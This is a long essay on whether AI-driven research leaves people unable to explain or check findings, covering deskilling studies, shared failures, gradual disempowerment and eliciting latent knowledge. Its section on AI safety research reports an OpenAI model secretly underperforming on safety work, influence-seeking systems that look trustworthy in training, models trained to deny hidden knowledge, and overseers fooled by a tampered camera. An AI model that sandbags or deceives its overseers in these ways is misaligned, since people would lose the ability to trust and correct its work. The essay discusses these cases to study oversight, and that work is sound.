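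Discoveries are easier to check automatically than explanations. A program can test a proof in Lean or time a piece of code, so an AI system can try thousands of versions and keep the ones that work. But no program can confirm that a person has understood something. Somebody has to learn the explanation and question it, and people don't get faster at learning every year the way models improve.

Suppose that explaining a result takes ten weeks, eight to write a clear account and two for specialists to study and challenge it. If AI eliminates the eight weeks of writing, explanation becomes five times faster. But that gain happens only once, and if the number of findings doubled every year, it would outgrow the gain in about two years and four months. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks in its own research that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of people's effort and become the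 bottleneck. Tao's pipeline of mathematical work has a similar bottleneck after discovery. Training more specialists would help, but it takes years.

Nobody seems to have measured the growth of both discovery and explanation in the same field. In mathematics, discovery was probably growing faster in late 2026, since OpenAI's October release alone would take a specialist decades to read. But a year of unusual results doesn't establish a lasting rate, and explanation may catch up if discovery slows.

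### How much research people already delegate

The most detailed figures come from AI companies, which use their own models to develop new ones. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weighted the tasks by the human working time they take, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

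OpenAI counts how often its agents succeed at research tasks without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. In October, the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

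How much faster this makes research is less certain. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. These findings are hard to check from outside because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Rundown AI adds that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

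People can understand work they have delegated, as a professor may understand an experiment that a student ran. OpenAI's researchers were still closely involved in the longer tasks over the summer. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, and little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. When OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, it found that humans had supplied them, although its coding agent helped produce key insights for the next version.

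Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one of the company's experiments, in which AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers in about a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

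By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems. Engineers direct and review the work, and the company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Another copy of Claude reads every proposed change and looks for bugs. It would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website, which is a good reason to use it. But each check that moves to a machine gives people one less chance to learn how the system works. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". In this one account, the employee noticed the loss of understanding only when something went wrong.

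Other researchers delegate less. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an early 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists, in which over 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents. The academics in the ChatGPT study asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT. They often asked it to suggest what to investigate, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

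### Skills that people lose or never learn

Premise 4 is that this kind of reliance weakens people's skills. Experienced people could get worse, or beginners could fail to become good. For a field that has to last for generations, the second is probably the greater danger, since today's experts will retire anyway.

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres, where each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI on some days to highlight possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth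 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of six points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have missed more. It would also be surprising if years of skill had disappeared in three months. Perhaps the doctors had come to expect a marker on the screen and looked less carefully without one, a habit they might quickly correct. Spotting a polyp also takes visual attention, whereas explaining a scientific result takes reasoning. The study gives some reason to think that experts can lose skills when they rely on AI, but it can't show that a biologist who relies on AlphaFold will forget how proteins work.

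In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment on how people learn something new. The participants were 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They completed coding tasks with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for the others. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need most when checking code written by AI.

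How much people learned depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole task were among the fastest but learned little about the library. Others who asked conceptual questions or had the assistant explain its code learned about as much as people working alone. But the experiment covered a single short session with a library that was new to everyone, so it couldn't show whether experts lose skills through disuse or whether the programmers would have caught up after a month of real work.

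Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the well-known experiments on students, described in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answer, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutoring group scored about the same as them.

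Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, which is the kind of illusion Messeri and Crockett warned about. But researchers, unlike teenagers copying answers to school exercises, chose their subject and usually want to know why a result holds. The pupils were also learning methods their teachers already understood, so the experiment can't show how AI affects people who are trying to explain something no one has explained before.

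AI can also help people learn faster. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 194 physics students at Harvard each studied two topics, one at home with an AI tutor and the other in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, which is a demanding comparison. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes with it, compared with an hour in class. Go players have also improved by studying AI. But the physics tutor took students through worked solutions one step at a time, and no such solution exists for a finding that nobody understands. The students also took their tests soon after the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered a year later.

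In the experiments, people learned less when AI did their thinking for them and as much or more when it made them think, so the results don't support the claim that using AI makes people less able in general. However, competition favours letting AI do the thinking, which is a problem for science. A programmer with a deadline has good reason to hand over the whole task, and a laboratory racing another will rarely ask its students to spend three weeks on something an agent can do in a morning. Premise 2 may therefore make premise 4 more likely than the experiments alone suggest.

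### Narrower topics and fewer newcomers

A field can lose skills even if none of its members becomes less capable. This can happen if they all come to work on the same problems, or if too few newcomers replace those who leave.

The largest study of the first possibility covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify research that used AI. They represented each paper as a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how much of the space different groups of papers covered. Research that used AI covered 4.63 per cent less of the space than research that did not, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers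 as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

These are correlations, and ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data. The study spans several decades and many kinds of AI, most of them much older than today's agents. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that more capable systems might offset the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. The contraction is also modest, at less than 5 per cent. It matters to the handover argument mainly because scientists who adopt AI gain a great deal personally, while the whole field suffers from having fewer people who know other subjects well.

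Fewer newcomers would be a bigger problem. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 doctoral students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 76.3 per cent expected it to be harder to get an academic post. All the respondents answered before the Riemann proof, and almost all before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts.

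DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026) also reports that more than half of the survey respondents who used AI in their research did not like using it. Even so, over 60 per cent paid for subscriptions themselves, and about 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to a fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

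The survey is too weak to show that mathematics is a dying field, though *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) takes it as a sign of one. The questionnaire started in one department and spread, so worried people may have been more likely to fill it in. It recorded people's expectations during an extraordinary few months, and many respondents may stay in the field. It also did not test anyone's mathematical ability.

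Employers' decisions may matter as much as young people's wishes. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, and that human internships there were likely to be scarce. Jeannot's prediction that universities would replace students with computing power also seems to fit OpenAI well. Researchers there now ask each other for help less often, too. Several teams held sessions to help colleagues with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The agents solve the problems faster, but people who used to explain their work to colleagues every week now do so less.

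A shortage of newcomers would take a long time to show. For example, a field with 1,000 specialists whose careers last thirty years loses about 33 to retirement each year. If it halved its yearly recruitment from 33 to about 17, it would still have 833 specialists after ten years and would fall to 500 only after thirty. By then, most of the people who could have trained replacements would be gone. Some writers fear that competition could shift control over whole societies to AI in similarly small steps, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

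Mathematicians could also change what they reward. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that AI will push their profession away from counting theorems and towards understanding, explaining and teaching. They want departments to hire people for their talks, discussions and mentoring as well as their papers, and to rely more on oral exams in graduate school. A young mathematician who can explain a machine's proof would have better prospects than one who can only produce another proof. This would affect both premises 3 and 4, since the field would gain explanations and keep the people who can give them. But departments would have to change while students are still applying, and those that hire for understanding would have to compete for money and prestige with those that still count papers.

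## What could go wrong if people act on findings nobody understands

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it works, and they still prescribe lithium on the same basis. Heidari and Mohseni cite both as treatments that people can reasonably use once trials have shown that they work. So even if understanding passes from people to AI systems, showing that harm will follow takes a further argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step on the way to a disaster does not support the other steps.

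People could be harmed in four main ways. Many systems could share an error that nobody has noticed. Systems could score well on every measure while the things people care about get worse. People could lose the means to contest decisions. They could also be unable to replace a system that has failed.

### Errors that many systems share

A finding may hold under the conditions in which people tested it but fail under others. If many organisations adopt it because it works, and conditions then change, their uses of it can all go wrong at once. Since nobody knows why the finding held, nobody can quickly tell which uses are still safe.

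Sharing a model makes hospitals more likely to fail together, though not more often on average. If each of ten hospitals uses a model with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the group will average one failure at one hospital every ten years, whether the models are identical or unrelated. But the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 100 with one shared model, compared with 1 in 10²⁰ with ten unrelated models. When all ten fail together, no hospital can take the others' patients, and none has normal results that would help reveal the error.

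An explanation helps people predict where a finding will stop holding. Microbiologists who know that abaucin works by disrupting lipoprotein transport can watch for mutations in the genes involved in it. If they didn't know, the first sign of resistance might be patients who fail to recover. Shalyt and colleagues say it is harder to map the limits of models that predict without explaining.

Still, experiments catch many errors even when nobody can explain the finding. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, its true error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time. A trial comparing the pneumonia model's admission decisions with doctors' decisions could have exposed the danger to asthmatic patients without anyone knowing its cause, though some patients might have died in the trial. Repeating an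 experiment in another laboratory catches lucky results, faked data and faulty equipment.

But test results apply only to cases like the ones people tested, and replication misses any error that all the laboratories share, such as a flaw in a common dataset. Testing systems one at a time can also miss how they affect each other. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a local shock that makes a few automated systems fail. Their failure changes the conditions around other systems, and those systems fail too because their conditions are now less like the ones they were trained on. Organisations can limit the damage by introducing a finding gradually and keeping some sites on a different method.

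### Success by the wrong measure

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also worries about what systems learn to pursue. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see what works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because there is no quick way to measure whether he has decided well.

Machine learning lets companies and governments try far more strategies than people could devise, so whatever they can measure tends to improve fastest. At first, people notice and correct measures that no longer track the goals behind them. As the strategies get harder to follow, correcting the measures becomes too difficult for people, so they give that job to systems that also learn by trial and error. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people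 would in fact be getting richer for a while.

More searching doesn't always make this problem worse. Suppose a city scores policing plans, and each score is the plan's true benefit plus a random measurement error. If both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of ten plans scores about 2.2 on average, and the best of a thousand scores about 4.6. In both cases, half of that average is error. Scoring a thousand plans instead of ten therefore roughly doubles both the city's overestimate and the true benefit of the plan it picks.

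Christiano's scenario requires plans that score well by distorting the measurement. Suppose one plan in a thousand cuts reported crime to almost nothing by making crimes nearly impossible to report. Anyone who understood how such a plan worked would reject it, but a city that compared plans only by reported crime would choose it. The city would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding one among ten plans, but would almost certainly find one among 10,000.

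A second measurement can often expose this kind of plan. For example, a survey that asks households whether they have been victims of crime doesn't depend on police reports. But officials may start choosing plans by the survey results too, and some things people care about, such as whether citizens are better informed, are hard to measure at all.

In the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that a half-controlled world would not last. If people had fairly well-behaved AI, they would use it to build better-behaved AI and undo harms such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such harms, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the intermediate period might be short. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

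### Losing the means to contest decisions

People who can't explain a finding will struggle to argue with a decision based on it. Suppose a health authority closes a rural hospital because a model predicts that closing it will save lives. Residents may suspect that the model doesn't account for icy roads, but they can't make that case if nobody can check whether it does.

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence across a whole society as AI systems replace them in the economy, culture and government by doing the work better or more cheaply. Institutions would then need people less. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, would have little incentive to represent its citizens. It may also use AI to influence what they think, which would make it harder for them to organise. Each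 loss would make the next harder to resist. The paper argues that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

Loss of control could start with ordinary advice. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains control as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose a manager checks all of a system's advice in the first month and 10 per cent less each month after that. Two years later, the manager checks about 8 per cent of it. A test at launch may have shown that no single answer could do much harm, but that result applied only while the manager was still checking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output departs from human values, people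 could lose control of important work while still holding the jobs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the economic step of their argument. It says that if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies and receive the income, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. People would also still choose which books and films to pay for. A few owners and officials might gain enormous power, but that is different from all of humanity losing power to AI. The essay guesses that humanity losing power to AI that does what people intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also suggests that failing to hand decisions to well-behaved AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

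Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people have always shaped how their societies use new technologies, and that conflict over AI could slow, redirect or reverse the process. That seems right, but opponents need to know what to oppose. Christiano expects most pushes for reform to be badly aimed, because people sense that something is wrong but can't say what.

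People can contest some decisions without understanding them. Voters can remove a government whose hospital closures are followed by more deaths, whatever its model predicted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. Such an adviser might find the missing roads in the hospital model, unless it had the same gap. Ownership protects people only if they know what their property is doing. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect. The critics' optimism therefore depends on people being able to tell whether an AI adviser is truthful.

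### When a system fails or disappears

People could also lose access to Heidari and Mohseni's oracle. A company might withdraw its system, a war might destroy the data centres, or a serious fault might force people to switch it off. People would keep the answers they already had. The vaccine would still work, and the proofs would still be valid. But if the virus changed, nobody could adapt the vaccine, and by then the older ways of developing one might have fallen out of use.

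The harm depends on how long people can manage without the system. Suppose a country has two years' supply of a drug that nobody can make without an AI system, and would need eight years to train chemists who could work out how to make it. If the system failed, the country would go six years without the drug. Heidari and Mohseni argue that, in the extreme, humanity's survival depends on being able to reconstruct, revise or replace the systems it relies on.

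The obvious safeguard is to back up the AI models, which are files that people can copy. Copies in several countries would protect against a bankruptcy or a fire, but not against a shortage of the chips needed to run the model or a fault in the model itself, which every copy would share. Organisations could also practise working without their AI systems for a week at a time. This would reveal missing skills before an emergency, but a week is too short to show whether a hospital or laboratory could solve new problems unaided.

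### When AI systems do the research on AI safety

All these dangers are easier to manage if the AI is trustworthy. Finding out whether a system is trustworthy takes research, and AI systems already do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. A company deciding whether to release a model may soon have to rely on safety tests that another model designed, ran and wrote up.

Errors in AI safety research are unusually hard to catch. If an AI-designed battery doesn't hold its charge, the people who use it find out. But a safety finding often concerns how a model will behave once it is more capable, or when nobody can check its work. People can't fully test those conditions beforehand, so they may not be able to tell sound research from research that only looks sound until the model is in use.

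Research can look better than it is without any intent to deceive. A system trained on reviewers' ratings learns to produce whatever reviewers rate highly, whether or not the research is good. Christiano also considers systems that seek influence for themselves, which would do well in training because doing well is a good way to gain influence. If people then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed "nice and straightforward", they would reward systems for seeming so. He does not know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes it more likely, but training changes a system gradually and may get its behaviour roughly right before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

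In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Two months earlier, according to the AI news site Transformer, the company had acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that it would probably not catch that model underperforming on purpose.

It would help if people could ask a model what is wrong with its work and rely on the answer. Researchers use the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the problem of getting a model to report information that is present in its internal calculations but may not appear in its output.

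*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, and its plans are too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show under each plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others would let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. The owner would approve either kind of plan because the videos look the same. To predict the false picture correctly, however, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering.

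The owner therefore trains an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal calculations. The training examples are simple cases in which people are sure of the answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two kinds of reporter that could result. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence. Their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?" would be:

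| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training examples look like the first two rows, where neither reporter makes errors, so they give no reason to prefer the honest one. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. Examples like the third row could make things worse, because people fooled by the camera would mark "yes" as correct and so train the reporter to agree with them.

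Which reporter the owner gets may depend on which is simpler to learn. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work on the vault, describes the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report* as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Translating the predictor's concepts may be easy if they are much like ours, but if they are unfamiliar, imitating a person may be simpler.

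One proposed solution is for the owner to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator makes little use of what only the predictor knows, so its answers should vary less. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in *ELK prize results*. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then describe that situation, so its answers would vary a great deal without being more honest. Adding cameras also has limits, since a system capable of sufficiently complex plans might fool them all.

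These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can construct even one plausible case in which it fails, and real models may be easier to deal with. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites experiments in which models could often estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers found patterns in a model's internal activity that tracked the truth. It proposes training a model with reviewers of varying quality, telling it each time how good the reviewer is, and later asking it to answer as if for an ideal reviewer, though nobody has one to compare the answers with.

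In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to discover the secret. The most effective techniques had the auditor write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secrets, so they could tell when the auditor was right. If an auditor finds no problem in real safety research, there may be none, or the auditor may have missed one.

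A solution to this problem would not require people to understand the research. If the reporter indicates that the diamond will be gone, the owner can reject the plan without knowing how the thief would fool the camera. Reliable reports could protect people from some of the dangers of acting on findings they don't understand.

### Checking work that nobody understands

Even without reliable reports from a system, people can check its methods, for example by trying them in a new setting. When Anthropic's agents developed a way for weak models to supervise stronger ones, tests on full-sized models showed that it did not transfer cleanly. But nobody can run this kind of test on models that don't exist yet.

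Checking a formal proof catches every invalid step, but it doesn't catch a wrong specification. An engineer could prove that a vault's camera will always show a diamond, and the proof would still be valid after a thief had stolen the diamond. Many safety properties are also hard to define formally. An engineer can state precisely that a program never writes outside a certain folder, but there is no agreed formal definition of honest research.

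Other AI systems can review work much faster than people can. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of serious flaws and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of those flaws will get past three reviewers. But if half of the flaws each reviewer misses are missed by every reviewer, perhaps because they all learned from similar data, about 5 per cent will get past three reviewers, and a hundred reviewers would do hardly any better. Human reviewers can share blind spots too, though people and AI systems may have different ones. Christiano adds that training automated checkers puts them under the same pressure to look good as the systems they check.

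People can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting some in research and counting how many the reviewers find, but this only works for the kinds of error people can think of. For other kinds, Heidari and Mohseni want a check that doesn't depend entirely on the systems being examined, which for now means people who understand the research. These people don't need to follow every result. They could focus on whether a specification captures what matters, whether the tests resemble real use, and whether the reviewers are independent. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason for human understanding would be weaker if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and had the right aims.

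### What a catastrophe would require

People lose something valuable when nobody can explain the vaccine, even if it never fails. But that loss is not a catastrophe, and neither is most of the harm described so far. A faulty hospital model that caused deaths for a year would be a disaster, but people could stop the harm by switching the model off.

Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the most extreme category for three permanent outcomes. These are human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. To reach the first two through acting on findings that nobody understands, roughly four things would have to be true:

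1. AI systems that control something essential act on a serious error, or pursue a goal that people don't share.
2. The harm spreads widely before people recognise it.
3. The available checks miss the problem, and people can't stop it in time.
4. Nobody survives, or the survivors can never rebuild.

A lack of understanding makes the later steps more likely, because people notice problems later, take longer to find the cause and have fewer skills to rebuild with. It doesn't give AI systems control over anything essential. If, purely for illustration, each of the four steps had a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole chain would have a probability of about 6 per cent. Raising the last three chances to 80 per cent would increase the total to about 26 per cent. The real numbers are unknown, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate them.

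People could permanently lose influence without a disaster if they gave up authority over important decisions and then lost every realistic way of getting it back. Delegation alone doesn't cause this as long as people can still overrule their systems, replace them or change the arrangement.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. Christiano is less confident that people would respond. They may wait for a clear warning before they accept the drawbacks of acting, and if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning. The case for waiting is stronger for harms that people notice quickly, such as falling incomes, than for the loss of expertise, which could take decades to show and about as long to reverse.

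## The reply that people have always relied on things they could not explain

People relied on things they could not explain long before AI existed, and usually benefited. The main objection to the handover argument is based on this history. Doctors and mathematicians have used unexplained results for generations while their understanding of other things kept growing, so perhaps they can do the same with AI's results.

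### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure form of aspirin in 1897. Doctors prescribed it for more than seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, that it stops the body making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. Until 1995, researchers did not know in detail how it disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins.

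General anaesthesia is older still. In 1846 the dentist William Morton gave a patient ether for a public operation in Boston, and surgeons elsewhere soon took up the practice. Researchers have since found many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how the drugs remove consciousness. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and researchers are still not certain how it works.

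People can use lithium safely without being able to explain how it affects the brain. The dose that helps a patient is not far below the dose that poisons one, so psychiatrists measure how much lithium is in the patient's blood.

Knowing how a drug works does not guarantee that it is safe either. Research on the enzyme that aspirin blocks led drug companies to design painkillers meant to be gentler on the stomach. One of them, Merck's Vioxx, went on sale in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

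But aspirin, ether and lithium are the successes. In the late 1950s doctors also gave pregnant women thalidomide for nausea, without knowing how it worked. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before its makers began withdrawing it in 1961, and researchers identified the protein responsible only in 2010. In defense of unexplained drugs, proper tests in pregnancy would probably have exposed the danger without anyone knowing how the drug worked, and governments responded by demanding better evidence of safety and effectiveness rather than a mechanism.

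### Proofs that almost nobody could master

Mathematicians faced the same problem in 1976, when Appel and Haken announced their computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. In a 1979 paper, Tymoczko argued that accepting it meant changing the idea of proof, because the case for the theorem now rested partly on a computer experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. After proving many theorems in the ordinary way, Simon starts announcing results whose proofs are too long to write out, and the Martians accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that those grounds came from engineering and physics rather than mathematics.

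Mathematicians gradually accepted the four-colour proof, partly because people had designed its strategy. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier checked the whole argument with a proof assistant. His check left little doubt that the theorem is true, but it did not produce a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much longer, and people wrote it. A group is roughly a complete set of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100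 mathematicians. Reading it at ten pages every working day would take six years.

Few people ever mastered the classification of finite simple groups. The mathematician Daniel Gorenstein declared it complete in 1983, but 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that others later found gaps, and that filling an important one in 2004 took 1,221 pages. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) treats the classification as possibly the first case of mathematics on an industrial scale, and examines how far it depended on trust and consensus. The classification is an extreme case, but Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* notes that many papers in pure mathematics now rely on catalogues of results that no single person can fully take in.

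In October 2026 Axiom announced that it had formalised the classification in Lean. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps to show nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to a claim that the theorem's 1986 proof depended on. The theorem is still true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues prove it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

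The classification supports the objection, since mathematicians relied for decades on a theorem that almost nobody had mastered, and the theorem held up. It also weakens one reply to the objection, that human understanding protects people from errors. Specialists understood the proof part by part and could question one another about it, yet a false claim stayed in the published version for forty years. AI agents working with a proof assistant exposed it in less than a month.

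### The philosophical case for relying on what works

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the objection a general form in a 1985 paper, *Epistemic Dependence*. People hold many of their beliefs because someone else has the evidence, and Hardwig argued that this can be rational even if they could not understand the evidence. Scientists also rely on each other in this way, and one of his examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

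Hardwig wrote about reliance on people, while Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend reliance on computer simulations, which Humphreys had called essentially opaque to humans. If researchers had to inspect every step of a simulation before believing its result, they could never believe one. Durán and Formanek instead adapt the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine may be luck.

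Since nobody can inspect the whole computation, the grounds for calling it reliable have to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek list four:

1. **Verification and validation.** Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
2. **Robustness.** They see whether models built in different ways give the same result.
3. **Track record.** They draw on the past successes and failures of the techniques involved.
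4. **Expert knowledge.** People who know the subject judge the assumptions and say what range of results is plausible.

They illustrate robustness with a comparison of two epidemic simulations. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, so that timing was unlikely to be a quirk of either simulation. Their estimates of how many people would be infected differed by 5 to 10 per cent, which the researchers traced to the regional model's assumption that people mix evenly.

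Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak ground on its own, but the other grounds partly depend on it. Somebody has to decide whether two models differ enough for their agreement to count as evidence, and an expert may have to explain why they disagree. Durán and Formanek also cite the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who say that experts can lose their expertise if they spend time away from their field. If reliance on AI erodes skills, as premise 4 of the handover argument claims, it would also weaken one of the grounds for relying on AI.

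Formal proof checking depends less on experts, but people still have to ask Buzzard's four questions about any code an AI system wrote. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet done this systematically for the results OpenAI released in October.

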